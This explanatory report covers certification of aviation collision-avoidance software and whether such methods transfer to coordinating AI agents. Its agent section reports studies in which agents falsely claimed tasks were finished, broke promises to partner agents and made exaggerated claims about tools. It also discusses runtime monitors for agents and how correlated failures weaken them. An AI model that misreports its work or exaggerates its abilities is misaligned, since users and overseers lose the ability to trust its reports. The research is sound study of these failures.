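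Five of 37 US drone incidents that federal investigators had examined since 2006 were mid-air collisions with crewed aircraft, according to figures given to GAO in 2024 and 2025. The count doesn't separate automated drones from those steered by a person. It also covers only incidents that led to a federal investigation, so it can't give a collision rate.

### Better algorithms or better rules?

Better software could have helped most at Washington, where TCAS detected the helicopter but was set not to give an advisory so close to the ground. Lowering the height limit would have required no new equipment on the helicopter, but pilots would still have had to respond correctly. Training may be a weak point. Investigators asked five pilots from the airline for the height below which TCAS stops giving advisories, and only one knew it.

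A robust policy can handle brief errors in reported positions, but persistent spoofing calls for a second source of data. ACAS X checks ADS-B broadcasts against replies from the other aircraft's transponder and can use the replies alone if the broadcasts are wrong, according to the NTSB. A drone that relies only on broadcasts has no such check. Only other sensors or wider use of transmitters would help with aircraft that broadcast nothing.

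At Überlingen, the first advisories were right, so the crews mainly needed a clear rule about which instruction to follow. Better training might also have helped, because none of the Tupolev crew had practised complete flight scenarios in a simulator. Software could have helped by reversing the advisories when the Tupolev kept descending, and version 7.1 of TCAS II has improved logic for this. But a reversal would have been risky, because the Tupolev's pilot briefly pulled back on the controls 30 s before the collision. If the Boeing had started to climb just as the Tupolev's crew decided to obey TCAS, both aircraft would have been climbing.

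An autopilot that followed TCAS would have removed the crew's hesitation, but its designers would still have had to decide in advance whether it should follow TCAS or the controller.

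## How do regulators approve such systems?

Before an aircraft may carry a new safety system, the developer has to show the regulator what could go wrong and why such failures will be rare enough. For software, most of the evidence is about how carefully the developer wrote and tested it. This approach suits hand-written rules like those of TCAS II better than learned software, for which it works badly. The evidence also covers only one product at a time, so no company has to show that its drone is safe alongside a competitor's unless a standard requires it.

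### From a hazard to a software level

Engineers begin with a hazard analysis, which lists the ways each function could fail and the worst effect of each failure. For large airliners, the effect determines both how often the failure may happen and how strictly the developer must build the software:

| Worst effect | Permitted rate | Software level | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
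| Catastrophic, usually with many deaths | 1 in a billion flight hours | A | Every condition, shown to change the decision by itself |
| Hazardous, with serious injuries or a few deaths | 1 in 10 million flight hours | B | Both outcomes of every decision |
| Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | 1 in 100,000 flight hours | C | Every statement in the code |

Levels D and E cover failures with minor effects or none.

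Engineers can estimate failure rates for hardware, which wears out. Software fails because of bugs, and engineers can't show by testing that bugs cause fewer than one failure in a billion hours, because that would take about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure (by the formula in the section on collision risk). Regulators therefore accept evidence of careful development instead of a measured failure rate.

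Airborne software developers usually follow DO-178C, an RTCA standard from 2011 with 71 objectives at level A and 26 at level D. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes its central rule, traceability. Every system requirement must lead, through more detailed software requirements, to code and tests, and every piece of code must lead back to a requirement. Code without one counts against the developer even if it works.

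Suppose drone A's software has to start a manoeuvre if another drone will pass within 50 m of it in less than 30 s. The code checks the time and the distance, and three tests cover it:

| Test | Time to closest approach | Predicted miss distance | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 s | 20 m | Manoeuvre |
| 2 | 40 s | 20 m | No manoeuvre |
| 3 | 20 s | 80 m | No manoeuvre |

Test 1 runs every statement, which is enough coverage for level C. Level B also needs a test in which the drone doesn't manoeuvre, such as test 2. Level A needs all three, because only test 3 shows that the distance matters. If a typing error had changed 50 m to 500 m, the software would pass the first two tests and fail the third.

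### Standards for equipment

DO-178C covers how developers build software, whatever its purpose. Performance standards such as DO-365 and DO-385A specify what equipment must do and how to test it. The FAA adopts many of these in technical standard orders, under which it can approve a manufacturer's unit before anyone installs it. Installing the unit on a particular type of aircraft requires separate approval.

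These standards help rival products work together, but some specify much more than others. The ACAS X standards specify the messages, the table of scores and the logic for using it. A manufacturer has to show that its unit gives the advisories the standard requires, but not that they are good advice, because the committee that wrote the standard had already studied that. DO-365, the detect-and-avoid standard, lets a manufacturer use DAIDALUS or another algorithm, so two approved products may suggest different turns in the same encounter.

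The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) describes the risk models in ACAS X as a product of machine learning. If so, regulators have already accepted one machine-learned system. But a computer calculated the ACAS X table from a model that engineers had written, and the table stayed fixed while researchers tested it. Every manufacturer copies that published table, whereas a company that trains its own network has no such table to copy.

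### Why learned software fits badly

Each of the 45 neural networks that researchers proposed for ACAS Xu has about 13,000 weights, and no requirement explains the value of any single weight. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the committee writing a new standard, identifies this as a gap in current certification. Training produces the detailed design, and engineers can't trace it directly to what the system is supposed to do. In a study that Zietsman quotes, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) described the link between requirements and implementation as "statistical rather than deterministic".

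Much of what a designer wants from a network is contained only in its training data. For example, a designer may want a drone to keep moving out of the way when a faster aircraft approaches from behind, but supply examples of good advice instead of writing a requirement. The network may still get the case wrong. Bak and Tran found such an encounter, in which the ACAS Xu networks turned the aircraft they were guiding back into the path of the approaching aircraft.

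Code coverage would not have revealed the problem. The code for these networks mostly repeats one operation, whose output is either a positive number or zero. A single encounter runs this operation 300 times and will almost certainly produce both outcomes. A handful of encounters would therefore give complete coverage, even at level A. The same would probably be true of a network with random weights.

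DO-178C also requires developers to test software against its requirements, so they couldn't rely on coverage alone. But those tests can check only a few of the situations a network might face. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a review of certification methods which found that none is enough at every level of risk. Formal verification, runtime monitors and restrictions on the system's design each meet only some of the objectives.

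*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report on three years of US research, describes collision avoidance as a promising use of machine learning, but finds that engineers are still unsure how to certify it.

### The standard that SAE and EUROCAE are writing

SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE have been working on machine learning together since 2019. Their planned standard has two names, ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe. According to Zietsman, it replaces three assumptions behind DO-178C:

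- Developers must define the full range of conditions in which the system will operate, since they can't write a complete set of detailed requirements.
- They must trace the model back to its data and training, because the code explains so little.
- They must show that its errors stay within statistical limits, because they can't specify every output exactly.

A system can meet a statistical safety limit and still fail in rare cases. The ACAS Xu networks could have passed a demanding statistical test even though they allowed collisions, which Bak and Tran found by searching backwards from crash states.

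The standard's first issue is deliberately narrow. Its August 2025 draft covered only supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, and only up to level C. It also required training to finish before the system entered service.

The ACAS Xu networks would meet the condition on training, because they learned to copy an existing table. They would probably exceed the limit on levels, because bad collision advice can have effects worse than "major". The standard would not cover the learned delivery-drone policies, because the committee has left reinforcement learning for a second issue.

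A runtime monitor might help with the limit on levels. Aviation's guidelines for system design let engineers assign a lower level to one part if an independent part provides enough protection. For a function whose failure would be catastrophic, a level A monitor could in principle supervise a level C network. ASTM's monitoring standard would still require the full assurance for the monitor. The draft also restricts how designers can combine learned parts with the rest of a system, so this arrangement may not always be possible.

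The committee was working through about 1,800 comments in 2025 and hoped to publish in June 2026. The target is now 31 December 2026, according to EUROCAE's *WG-114*, and a study of what reinforcement learning would require is due in June 2027.

### Rules in Europe and plans in the US

EASA published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. They are meant to bring aviation into line with the EU's AI Act. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) sorts AI systems by the part that people play. Level 1 systems assist people, level 2 systems work with them under their supervision, and level 3 systems may operate with little or no human intervention in real time. (These have nothing to do with software levels A to E.)

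The proposal covers levels 1 and 2. It excludes systems that could fail catastrophically and systems that learn in service, according to *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, by the editors of the drone website 120mAGL. Drones that avoid one another without human supervision would be at level 3. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released draft guidance that also covers level 3 and reinforcement learning, and took comments until 12 August. The guidance is a step towards future rules but isn't itself a rule.

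*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that public comments on the proposed rules closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet responded to them in September. A second proposal will adapt the rules to particular areas of aviation. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants AI systems to be open to scrutiny and their workings to be accessible after a failure. It argues that calling a system "AI" doesn't justify accepting less control or understanding.

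The FAA's roadmap for AI safety in aircraft sets out principles and plans but no binding requirements. It separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting. Learning AI may change in ways that make it less safe, according to a passage quoted in Military Aerospace's *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*. The FAA plans separate methods for the two kinds and wants to start with low-risk uses.

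| Document | Position in late 2026 | Learning in service |
|---|---|---|
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft, due by 31 December 2026 | Excluded |
| EASA's proposed rules | Comments closed, final version pending | Excluded |
| FAA roadmap | Published in 2024, not binding | No approval method yet |

None of these documents gives developers a way to get approval for a system that keeps learning after deployment. Developers can collect data in service, train a new version on the ground and seek approval for that version. But Unmanned Airspace reports that, according to the FAA, the need for safety assurance limits how often they can do this.

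### The US proposal for drones

The FAA's proposed Part 108 would make approval less demanding for drones than for airliners. It would cover drones weighing up to 1,320 lb (599 kg) that fly beyond the operator's sight at or below 400 ft. A company would need a permit for lower-risk flights or a certificate for higher-risk ones, and the company, rather than an individual pilot, would be responsible for the flights. The manufacturer would declare that its drone meets standards the FAA has accepted, so the FAA would not have to certify each design in the traditional way.

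A companion rule, Part 146, would let the FAA certify companies that provide data services to drone operators, including those that check flight plans for conflicts. The FAA could inspect certified providers, which would have continuing duties such as managing safety and cybersecurity.

Congress told the FAA in 2024 to propose these rules within four months and finish them within 16 months of the proposal. The FAA published the proposal on 7 August 2025, nearly 11 months late, so the final rules were due on 7 December 2026. It missed that deadline too, according to *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026). On the morning of 8 December, the rules were still with the White House office that reviews regulations, where they had been since 10 July.

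The drone industry wants the FAA to publish both rules at once. Scott Shtofman of the Association for Uncrewed Vehicle Systems International, an industry group, said operators had built their plans around Congress's timetable. He wants a clear path for companies that already fly under waivers, and requirements proportionate to the risk.

### Should a crewed aircraft yield to a drone?

Pilots' groups object most to the proposed change in right of way, which would require a crewed aircraft that doesn't broadcast its position to yield to a drone. Ryan lists three exceptions: aircraft arriving at or leaving an airport or heliport, aircraft in the controlled airspace around busier airports, and aircraft over the most densely populated areas.

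The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) wants to keep the existing principle that priority depends on how easily each aircraft can manoeuvre. It also wants drones to be able to detect and avoid all aircraft, including those that don't broadcast. It has asked the FAA to publish a revised proposal for comment before finishing the rule.

Simple arithmetic supports AOPA's concern. A light aircraft flying at 50 m/s and a delivery drone flying at 15 m/s approach each other head-on at 65 m/s. A pilot needs 12.5 s to recognise another aircraft and manoeuvre, so would have to spot the drone from about 800 m away. At that distance, a drone 1.5 m wide looks about as wide as a 2 mm object seen from a metre away. If the drone can't detect the aircraft either, the rule would determine who was at fault but do little to prevent the collision.

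The rule would work better if it persuaded more pilots to broadcast, because drones could then detect and yield to them without extra sensors. But the shortage of cheap, reliable transmitters would still make this difficult. In January 2026, the FAA reopened public comments on this part of the proposal. It hasn't published the final rule, so it's unclear whether it will keep the provision.

### How Europe certifies U-space providers

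Europe already certifies the companies that provide U-space services. A provider gets its certificate from the aviation authority of the country where it is based, or from EASA if it is based outside the EU. It can then offer its services in other EU countries without a new certificate for each one.

Part 146 would create a similar duty, but with one national regulator. A larger difference is that a European country must assess the risks in an airspace, including those from crewed traffic, before designating it as U-space. It can then set requirements for the drones and services that operate there. The US proposal relies more on general rules for operators and service providers across the country.

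In Europe, pilots of crewed aircraft in U-space airspace who aren't receiving an air traffic control service must share their position electronically with the service providers. They can use cheaper methods than a full ADS-B transmitter, including some that work over mobile phone networks. A US pilot under Part 108 could choose not to broadcast but would lose right of way in many places. The European rule gives drones better information, though only where a country has set up U-space.

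### Who is responsible when two approved drones collide?

Suppose the makers of A and B, the two head-on drones from the first example, must each show that their drone can stay 50 m away from an aircraft that holds its course. Both companies trace every line of code to a requirement, pass every test and get approval. Their drones then meet, choose clashing manoeuvres and collide.

The FAA's roadmap makes "the system designer and AI developer, not the AI itself" responsible for meeting a system's requirements, but both designers here met theirs. The mistake was in the requirement, which covered only aircraft that hold their course. Whoever wrote or accepted that requirement is at least partly to blame, and that may be a standards committee, a regulator or both.

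Investigators already look beyond the individual product, as the BFU did when it partly blamed contradictory instructions for the Überlingen collision. But investigations assign responsibility only after an accident. EASA's paper still lists responsibility for advanced automation among the questions regulators should ask applicants. In the World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026), Eding Yi of the University of Hong Kong argues that besides certifying the machines, regulators must define what authority the machines have and who is responsible for harm.

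Regulators could prevent the head-on collision by requiring each product to be compatible with others. TCAS does this with its coordination messages, which a manufacturer can test without knowing how the other aircraft chooses its advisories. NASA's criterion would work similarly, because a company can trace the requirement "every horizontal manoeuvre must satisfy the formula" to its code and test it by itself. If the drones then collided because A had broken the formula, A's maker would be responsible. If both had followed it, investigators would have to examine the formula's assumptions, such as accurate position data and only two aircraft.

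Software updates create another difficulty. Under the FAA's roadmap, the developer of a learned system has to consider the conditions the system will meet throughout its life. If those conditions change later, the FAA handles the consequences through its programme for monitoring safety in service. An update to drone B's software changes the conditions for drone A, but A's maker may not find out until the two drones have a near miss.

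The aviation standard DO-330 sets a stricter rule for the software tools that developers use in certification. Zietsman explains that if a tool's operating environment changes, the developer has to show that the new environment is equivalent or have the tool approved again. A similar rule for drones would require A's maker to check its evidence whenever B's behaviour changed. For that to work, B's maker would have to announce the change and give A's maker enough information, or a working copy of the software, to test against.

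## Which of these methods could work for general AI agents?

General AI agents are programs, usually built on language models, that browse the web, write code or spend money for a user. Like drones, they come from different makers and increasingly act on the same things. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues warn that developers build and test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact.

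"Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI" describes three kinds of failure. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate when they should be competing, for example by keeping prices high. Aviation's methods deal almost entirely with miscoordination, because all aircraft operators want to avoid collisions.

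Two examples show how far these methods might apply to general AI agents. In the first, two purchasing agents share a company budget of $1,000, and each is about to spend $600. In the second, two coding agents work on the same program for different users. One user wants a list sorted ignoring capitalization, and the other wants an option to sort it in reverse. Each agent rewrites the line that sorts the list. Each rewrite works on its own, but keeping one discards the other.

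| Method | Shared budget | Shared line of code |
|---|---|---|
| Published criterion | Works if each agent keeps to a fixed share | No known formula to check |
| Declaring actions first | Works if agents reserve money before spending it | Detects the clash but doesn't resolve it |
| Runtime monitor | Works only if it guards the account itself | Nothing to check, since each edit is harmless |
| Testing with rival designs | Can reveal overspending | Can reveal the clash if the tests cover both requests |
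| Certification and investigation | Can establish who broke a spending rule | Can explain the failure afterwards |

### Two agents that each pass their own tests

The sorting example comes from Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*. They built 155 tasks for pairs of coding agents. In "contradictory" tasks, both agents have to change the same code. In "complementary" tasks, one agent's code has to work with the other's. Every task has a solution that satisfies both users. Claude Opus 4.8 attempted 85 of them:

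| How the work was done | Contradictory tasks solved | Complementary tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% |
| Two agents at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two at once, aware but unable to communicate | 26% | 60% |
| Two at once, exchanging messages freely | 20% | 63% |
| Two at once, announcing each change | 22% | 71% |

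Six other combinations of models and agent software showed the same pattern. On average, they solved 60% of contradictory tasks with one agent and 19% with two unaware agents.

Poor programming doesn't explain the drop. In 58% of the failures on contradictory tasks, each agent's code passed its own tests, but no combination of the two agents' code passed both sets. When agents had the tests in advance, one agent with both requests solved 98% of contradictory tasks, but two agents, each with its own tests, solved 38%. The designers of the two head-on drones had the same problem.

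### A published criterion

NASA's criterion for separately designed aircraft works because velocities add. Spending also adds, so a similar rule would work for the budget. If each purchasing agent may spend at most $500, their combined spending cannot exceed the budget, whatever software they use. But the rule is wasteful, because neither agent can buy its $600 item even if the other buys nothing.

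Edits to a program don't add in this way. If a project published a rule that new features must leave existing behaviour unchanged, both coding agents could obey it by adding an optional setting and still rewrite the same line in incompatible ways. There seems to be no formula that each agent could check alone to guarantee that the combined edits work.

A written convention can still help without giving a guarantee. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, asked language models to write programs that could cooperate with strangers. In one of the games, Hanabi, players see each other's cards but not their own. They can give only a few hints, so they need to interpret each hint the same way.

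Each model wrote six programs, with up to two hours for each. Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored an average of 14.87 points out of 25 when paired with an outside bot. When the researchers gave the model a written description of the bot's conventions, the average rose to 20.25. The bot scores 21.05 with a copy of itself. An older learned policy scored 24.12 with a copy of itself but only 5.19 with the bot.

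Programs written by different companies' models also cooperated well in two other games, which is encouraging evidence that independent designers can coordinate through a published text. But the players in these games share a single score, and a misread hint only loses them points. And with bots trained on records of human play, two of the four models did better when given the description of the conventions and two did worse.

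### Declaring actions before taking them

Like the drone operators' shared register, much of the software that agents use can already reject an action that relies on out-of-date information. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) lists databases, web servers and Kubernetes, a common system for running programs across many computers.

For the budget, the first agent could reserve $600, leaving $400, so the account would reject the second agent's purchase. Software is easier than aviation in this respect, because reserving airspace doesn't physically stop another aircraft from entering it.

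It is harder to know what an agent should declare. A drone's plan lists everywhere it will fly, but a coding agent often finds out which files it needs only as it works. Its actions may also depend on something it has read but not changed. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, recorded a failure of this kind on a live Kubernetes system:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Start | A faulty update has left three services running a bad version. Agent A lists them for repair. |
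| 4.5 s | Agent B, which has to set up a trial copy of one service, reads which version the service is running. |
| 6.1 s | B creates the copy, using the bad version. |
| 8.2 s | A repairs the three services on its list, which doesn't include the copy. |

Both agents reported success, but the trial copy was left with the bad version, ready for users. This happened because B had relied on information that A was about to make out of date. A check for overlapping changes would have found nothing wrong, because the agents never changed the same thing. The result would have been correct if either agent had finished before the other started.

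Lyu and colleagues tested ten pairs of tasks that could clash like this, with ten runs of each. Without coordination, only 13% of runs ended correctly. They compared three remedies with simply running one agent after the other:

| Remedy | Speed compared with taking turns | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Lock everything an agent reads until it finishes | 1.04 times | The agents blocked each other 0.81 times per run |
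| Restart an agent if something it read has changed | 0.93 times | Restarts used 83% more text processing |
| Notify the agent and let it repair its work | 1.4 times | The notified agent misjudged the change in 5 of 100 runs |

CoAgent introduced the third remedy. In the trial-copy example, the system notified B that the service's version had changed, and B corrected only that detail. This took 6.4 s, compared with about 29 s for a full restart.

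CoAgent's guarantee depends on every agent obeying the protocol and correctly judging which of its actions a change affects. The system must also be able to undo each action, and a payment to a fraudster or an email to a customer may be impossible to undo. Both agents in these tests used the same model and ran on the same system, so the results don't show how agents with rival designs would behave.

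A system can also be too cautious. If any change to a project forced every agent to check its work again, a busy project would make little progress. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* compares this broad rule with two narrower ones. One checks whether anything the agent read has changed, and the other checks only whether the condition for the agent's action still holds. For the purchasing agent, that condition is that at least $600 remains.

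### Why detecting a clash isn't enough

A version check would catch the clash over the sorting code. It would reject the second agent's edit because the line had changed, and that agent would have to start again from the first agent's version. The agents would in effect take turns, and taking turns raised success on contradictory tasks from 16% to 54%.

A drone operator whose plan is refused can usually choose another route or take off later. The second coding agent has no such alternative and must understand the first agent's edit and fit its own around it. Mediratta and colleagues found that the second agent overwrote the first one's work in 23% of hand-offs on contradictory tasks. Across both kinds of task, letting agents see the history of edits raised the overwrite rate from 15% to 30%. Judging from the records, agents often seem to have mistaken the other's edit for a failed attempt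 at their own task.

Exchanging messages doesn't reliably help agents coordinate. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of agents on 652 coding tasks. Pairs using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about 25%, roughly half as many as a single agent doing both agents' work. When agents could exchange messages, their edits overlapped less often, but they solved no more tasks. They could agree on which lines each would edit without agreeing on what the code should do.

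The researchers reviewed 50 failures by hand. In 42%, an agent had a clear account of its partner's plan but acted as though the partner would not carry it out. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised, and the rest were failures to communicate. In a smaller test, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 30.0% with four. The models tested are now old, but Mediratta and colleagues found similar problems with newer ones.

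*Before the Pull Request* (2026) found that agents still duplicated each other's work when they could only announce which task they were taking, but not when they also shared a record of the work. Agents' work can also fail when combined, even if it has no visible overlap, and *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) uses hidden tests to find such cases. In 53% of the failures on Mediratta and colleagues' complementary tasks, the agents' work combined cleanly but was inconsistent about something like a name or the data format.

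*Position* (2026), a paper on controlling simultaneous work by agents, treats promises made in ordinary language as a resource that agents share. Unlike a file, a promise such as "I'll handle the tests" usually has no version number, so software can't easily detect when the promise changes.

### Identity and honest reports

Other equipment can check some of what an aircraft broadcasts. An AI agent's message can contain false claims about who sent it, or about what the sender can do or has finished.

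Registries could help agents identify each other. *Using the NANDA Index Architecture in Practice* (2025) describes a registry that stores agents' cryptographic identifiers, descriptions of their abilities, trust information and activity logs. Shared protocols help agents communicate. Lyu and colleagues use MCP, which connects agents to tools, and A2A, which carries requests between agents. Like ADS-B, these protocols make messages readable across products, but an agent can't learn from them how another agent will choose its next action.

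A verified identity doesn't make a report accurate. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks probing agents that had email, files and a chat service. The eleven cases they describe include agents being deceived about someone's identity and unsafe practices spreading from one agent to another. In several cases, agents reported that they had finished a task when they hadn't.

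Agents can also exaggerate when they describe abilities. *Toolflation* (2026) ran 20 simulated markets in which selling agents described software tools and buying agents made 166,320 choices among these tools. The sellers distorted the markets by tailoring their descriptions to the buyers, and the researchers counted the unsupported claims. Exaggerating is harder for a drone because radar can measure its speed.

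### A monitor around an unverified agent

Researchers have also built runtime monitors for language-model agents. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) lets users write rules that each have a triggering event, a condition to check and a response. For example, when an agent is about to transfer money, a rule could check whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, ask the user to confirm.

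Software often has a simpler fallback than aviation because it can stop, while an aeroplane can't stop in mid-air. Pausing a payment is usually harmless, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a database could leave it unusable.

Wang and colleagues tested their rules on three kinds of agent:

| Agent | Result with hand-written rules |
|---|---|
| Coding agent | Caught over 90% of risky programs |
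| Household robot | Completed no hazardous tasks; success on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26% |
| Self-driving car | Obeyed the law in all eight scenarios |

The researchers wrote these rules for the hazards in the tests, which gave the rules an advantage. The rules also caused needless interventions. The researchers judged 58 of the 333 flagged programs harmless and let them run. Rules written by OpenAI's o1 language model caught 87% of the risky code but prevented law-breaking in only five of the eight driving scenarios.

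Other systems can check sequences of actions. For example, one could require an agent to get approval before it sends a payment. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) reports that its system enforced every rule in its tests with no harmful outcomes. Such a system guarantees only that the agent follows the written rules, so people still have to work out which rules are needed.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) applies the assume-guarantee contracts described earlier to language-model agents. A monitor checks every proposed action against the contracts and can block it, replace it or refer it to a person. It also reports whether the assumption or the guarantee failed, which would help establish responsibility.

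A separate monitor on each agent is still not enough to protect the shared budget. If both monitors read a balance of $1,000 at the same moment and each approves a $600 purchase, the agents overspend by $200. The account itself has to make the check, because it can process one request at a time. Monitors would not block either edit to the sorting code, since neither is dangerous.

Designers also can't assume that an agent and its monitor fail independently. Suppose 1 in 1,000 payments an agent proposes is harmful, and its monitor misses 1 in 100 harmful payments. If their mistakes are unrelated, 1 in 100,000 proposed payments is harmful and gets through. If both use the same language model and misread the same invoices, the rate could be as high as 1 in 1,000. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) aims to certify combinations of agents without assuming that their failures are independent.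 Its contracts have hard limits, as well as soft limits that an agent may break if it recovers in time.

### Testing against rival designs

Aviation's encounter models rely on a large record of past flights, a few variables and a measurable harm, the near mid-air collision. But for coding agents, failure depends on what two users wanted, and the relevant state may include every file in a project and every message the agents have read.

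A controlled test can still produce something like a risk ratio. On Mediratta and colleagues' contradictory tasks, unaware agents failed 84% of the time and agents taking turns failed 46% of the time, so the ratio for taking turns is 0.46 / 0.84 ≈ 0.55. The ratio for announcing changes is 0.93. Both are above 0.32, ICAO's loosest limit for airliners.

These ratios don't show how often agents would clash in practice, because the researchers chose tasks that clash. Estimating that would require records of how often real users ask for incompatible changes at the same time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that multi-agent failures often emerge unexpectedly and are hard to demonstrate in a laboratory. It recommends combining theory, simulation, deliberate attacks and field tests.

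Simulated markets are one way to test larger groups. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) provides an open-source market in which agents represent buyers and sellers. *BazaarBench* (2026) comes closer to the mixed-fleet test that aviation needs. It runs a second-hand market for 30 simulated days with 100 agents that all use the same model. Researchers then go back to a saved point and switch 20 agents to a different model. All the agents keep their goods and trading histories, so the new model joins partway through trading. The platform's records let the researchers trace six types of safety failure to particular transactions.

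Such tests are easier to arrange for AI agents than for drones. Researchers can often rent access to rival companies' models without seeing how they work. Chirra and colleagues did this to pair programs from different models. But a simulated market, like an encounter model, may leave out the situation that causes the first serious accident.

### Certification and accident investigation

Aircraft certification depends on requirements that engineers can trace to code and tests, and on equipment changing slowly, as the long wait for ACAS X shows. Companies replace language models far more often, so evidence about one version may be out of date before an aviation-style approval is complete.

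General agents also lack a fixed list of functions to certify. A certifier could check that a purchasing agent never exceeds a spending limit, but "writes code that works with other people's changes" is too vague to test completely. Certifying narrow components, such as an account that blocks payments over the limit, therefore seems more practical than certifying whole agents.

Public documentation is a more modest start. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) describes 30 widely used agents, including how independently they act, how they interact with other systems and how their developers evaluated them. The index helps users compare products, but it doesn't require the agents to be compatible with each other.

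Accident investigation probably transfers better, because investigators can work backwards from one event without a complete specification. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) says they would need logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools it used. It recommends that governments set up secure incident reporting and require companies to keep these records, as governments do in aviation.

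Investigators of the sorting failure could compare the two requests, the edits and how the project combined them. They might find that neither agent broke a rule and that the project needed a rule for simultaneous edits. Similarly, the Überlingen investigators partly blamed contradictory instructions. But *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) calls incident analysis "nascent" in AI safety.

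### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want proofs to cover much more than spending limits. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and others, proposes that an advanced AI system should come with a quantitative guarantee produced by three components:

- a **world model**, which describes how the system's outputs could affect its surroundings;
- a **safety specification**, which states what must not happen;
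- a **verifier**, which checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The proofs about ACAS X fit this description. Their world model consists of equations of motion, their specification is that no NMAC occurs, and their verifier is a computer proof assistant.

Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that people should be "extremely skeptical" of claims that formal verification will soon provide strong guarantees against major AI threats. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that this approach only shifts the problem to showing that the world model matches the world. He would rather study the threats directly.

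*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a world model can be deliberately cautious instead of exact, for example by predicting only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. The guarantee can also be a limit on the probability of harm, and it can cover a short period, after which the system must pass another check or shut down. If observations stop matching the model, a runtime monitor can switch to a safer controller.

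Cleaveland and colleagues' proof for ACAS X cautiously assumes that the intruder can do anything within a limit on its acceleration. The nearest equivalent for software agents is probably a limit on permissions. If agent B can't write to the payments system, agent A's designer can rule out that kind of interference without modelling B's reasoning. But the more permissions a general agent needs to be useful, the weaker this kind of guarantee becomes.

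A commenter on Dickson's post raises another objection, which is especially relevant to agents with different designers. The commenter accepts that engineers could prove that a program is free of certain bugs. But to prove that it never triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's database server, they would need a model of that server and of all the other software the program might affect. Similarly, in the sorting example, a proof that one edit meets its user's request would not take the other edit into account.

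Steve Omohundro, who has proposed similar ideas with Max Tegmark, replied to Dickson that designers can build systems to be verifiable, so they don't need to verify arbitrary software. An untrusted AI could propose an action with a proof that the action is safe, and a simple trusted program could check the proof. He also reported that experts expected AI to prove theorems as well as people with PhDs by 2026.

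AI has since passed that mark. Chirra and colleagues cite OpenAI's breakthrough on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, which involved about 10,000 agents working together. This greatly weakens the objection that proofs take too much human labour. The objections from Hatfield-Dodds and the commenter remain, because an AI that is better at proofs can still prove the wrong thing or rely on a wrong model of the world.

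*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) develops an idea close to Omohundro's. While an agent prepares an action and a checker examines its proof, a control routine keeps the contract satisfied by waiting, correcting the situation or closing the contract. The paper's example is a limit on computing use. Such proofs seem most promising for quantities that software can measure, such as money and computing use.

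### When agents have different aims

Coordination methods may fail when an agent can gain by breaking the rules. Drone companies may compete over whose aircraft gives way, but none of them wants a crash. Two agents negotiating a sale may have no such shared interest.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models in four games that reward selfish choices. In one, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 3. A player therefore gains a point by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other player does.

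An enforceable contract can change this. Suppose a player who refuses must give 2 points to one who cooperates. If the other player cooperates, refusing now earns 3 − 2 = 1 point, while cooperating earns 2. If the other player refuses, cooperating now earns 0 + 2 = 2 points, while refusing earns 1. Cooperation is then the better choice in both cases.

The researchers told each model to maximise its own points, and measured how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved:

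| Arrangement | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| No mechanism | 7% |
| Information about other players' past behaviour | 23–32% |
| Repeated games with the same player | 59% |
| A mediator who can choose for players that delegate | 70% |
| Contracts with payments | 80% |

The two most effective arrangements, contracts and mediation, depend on something outside the agents. Contracts need an enforcer, and a mediator resembles an air traffic controller whom the players choose to obey. The tests used simple games with known payoffs, and some of the models are now old.

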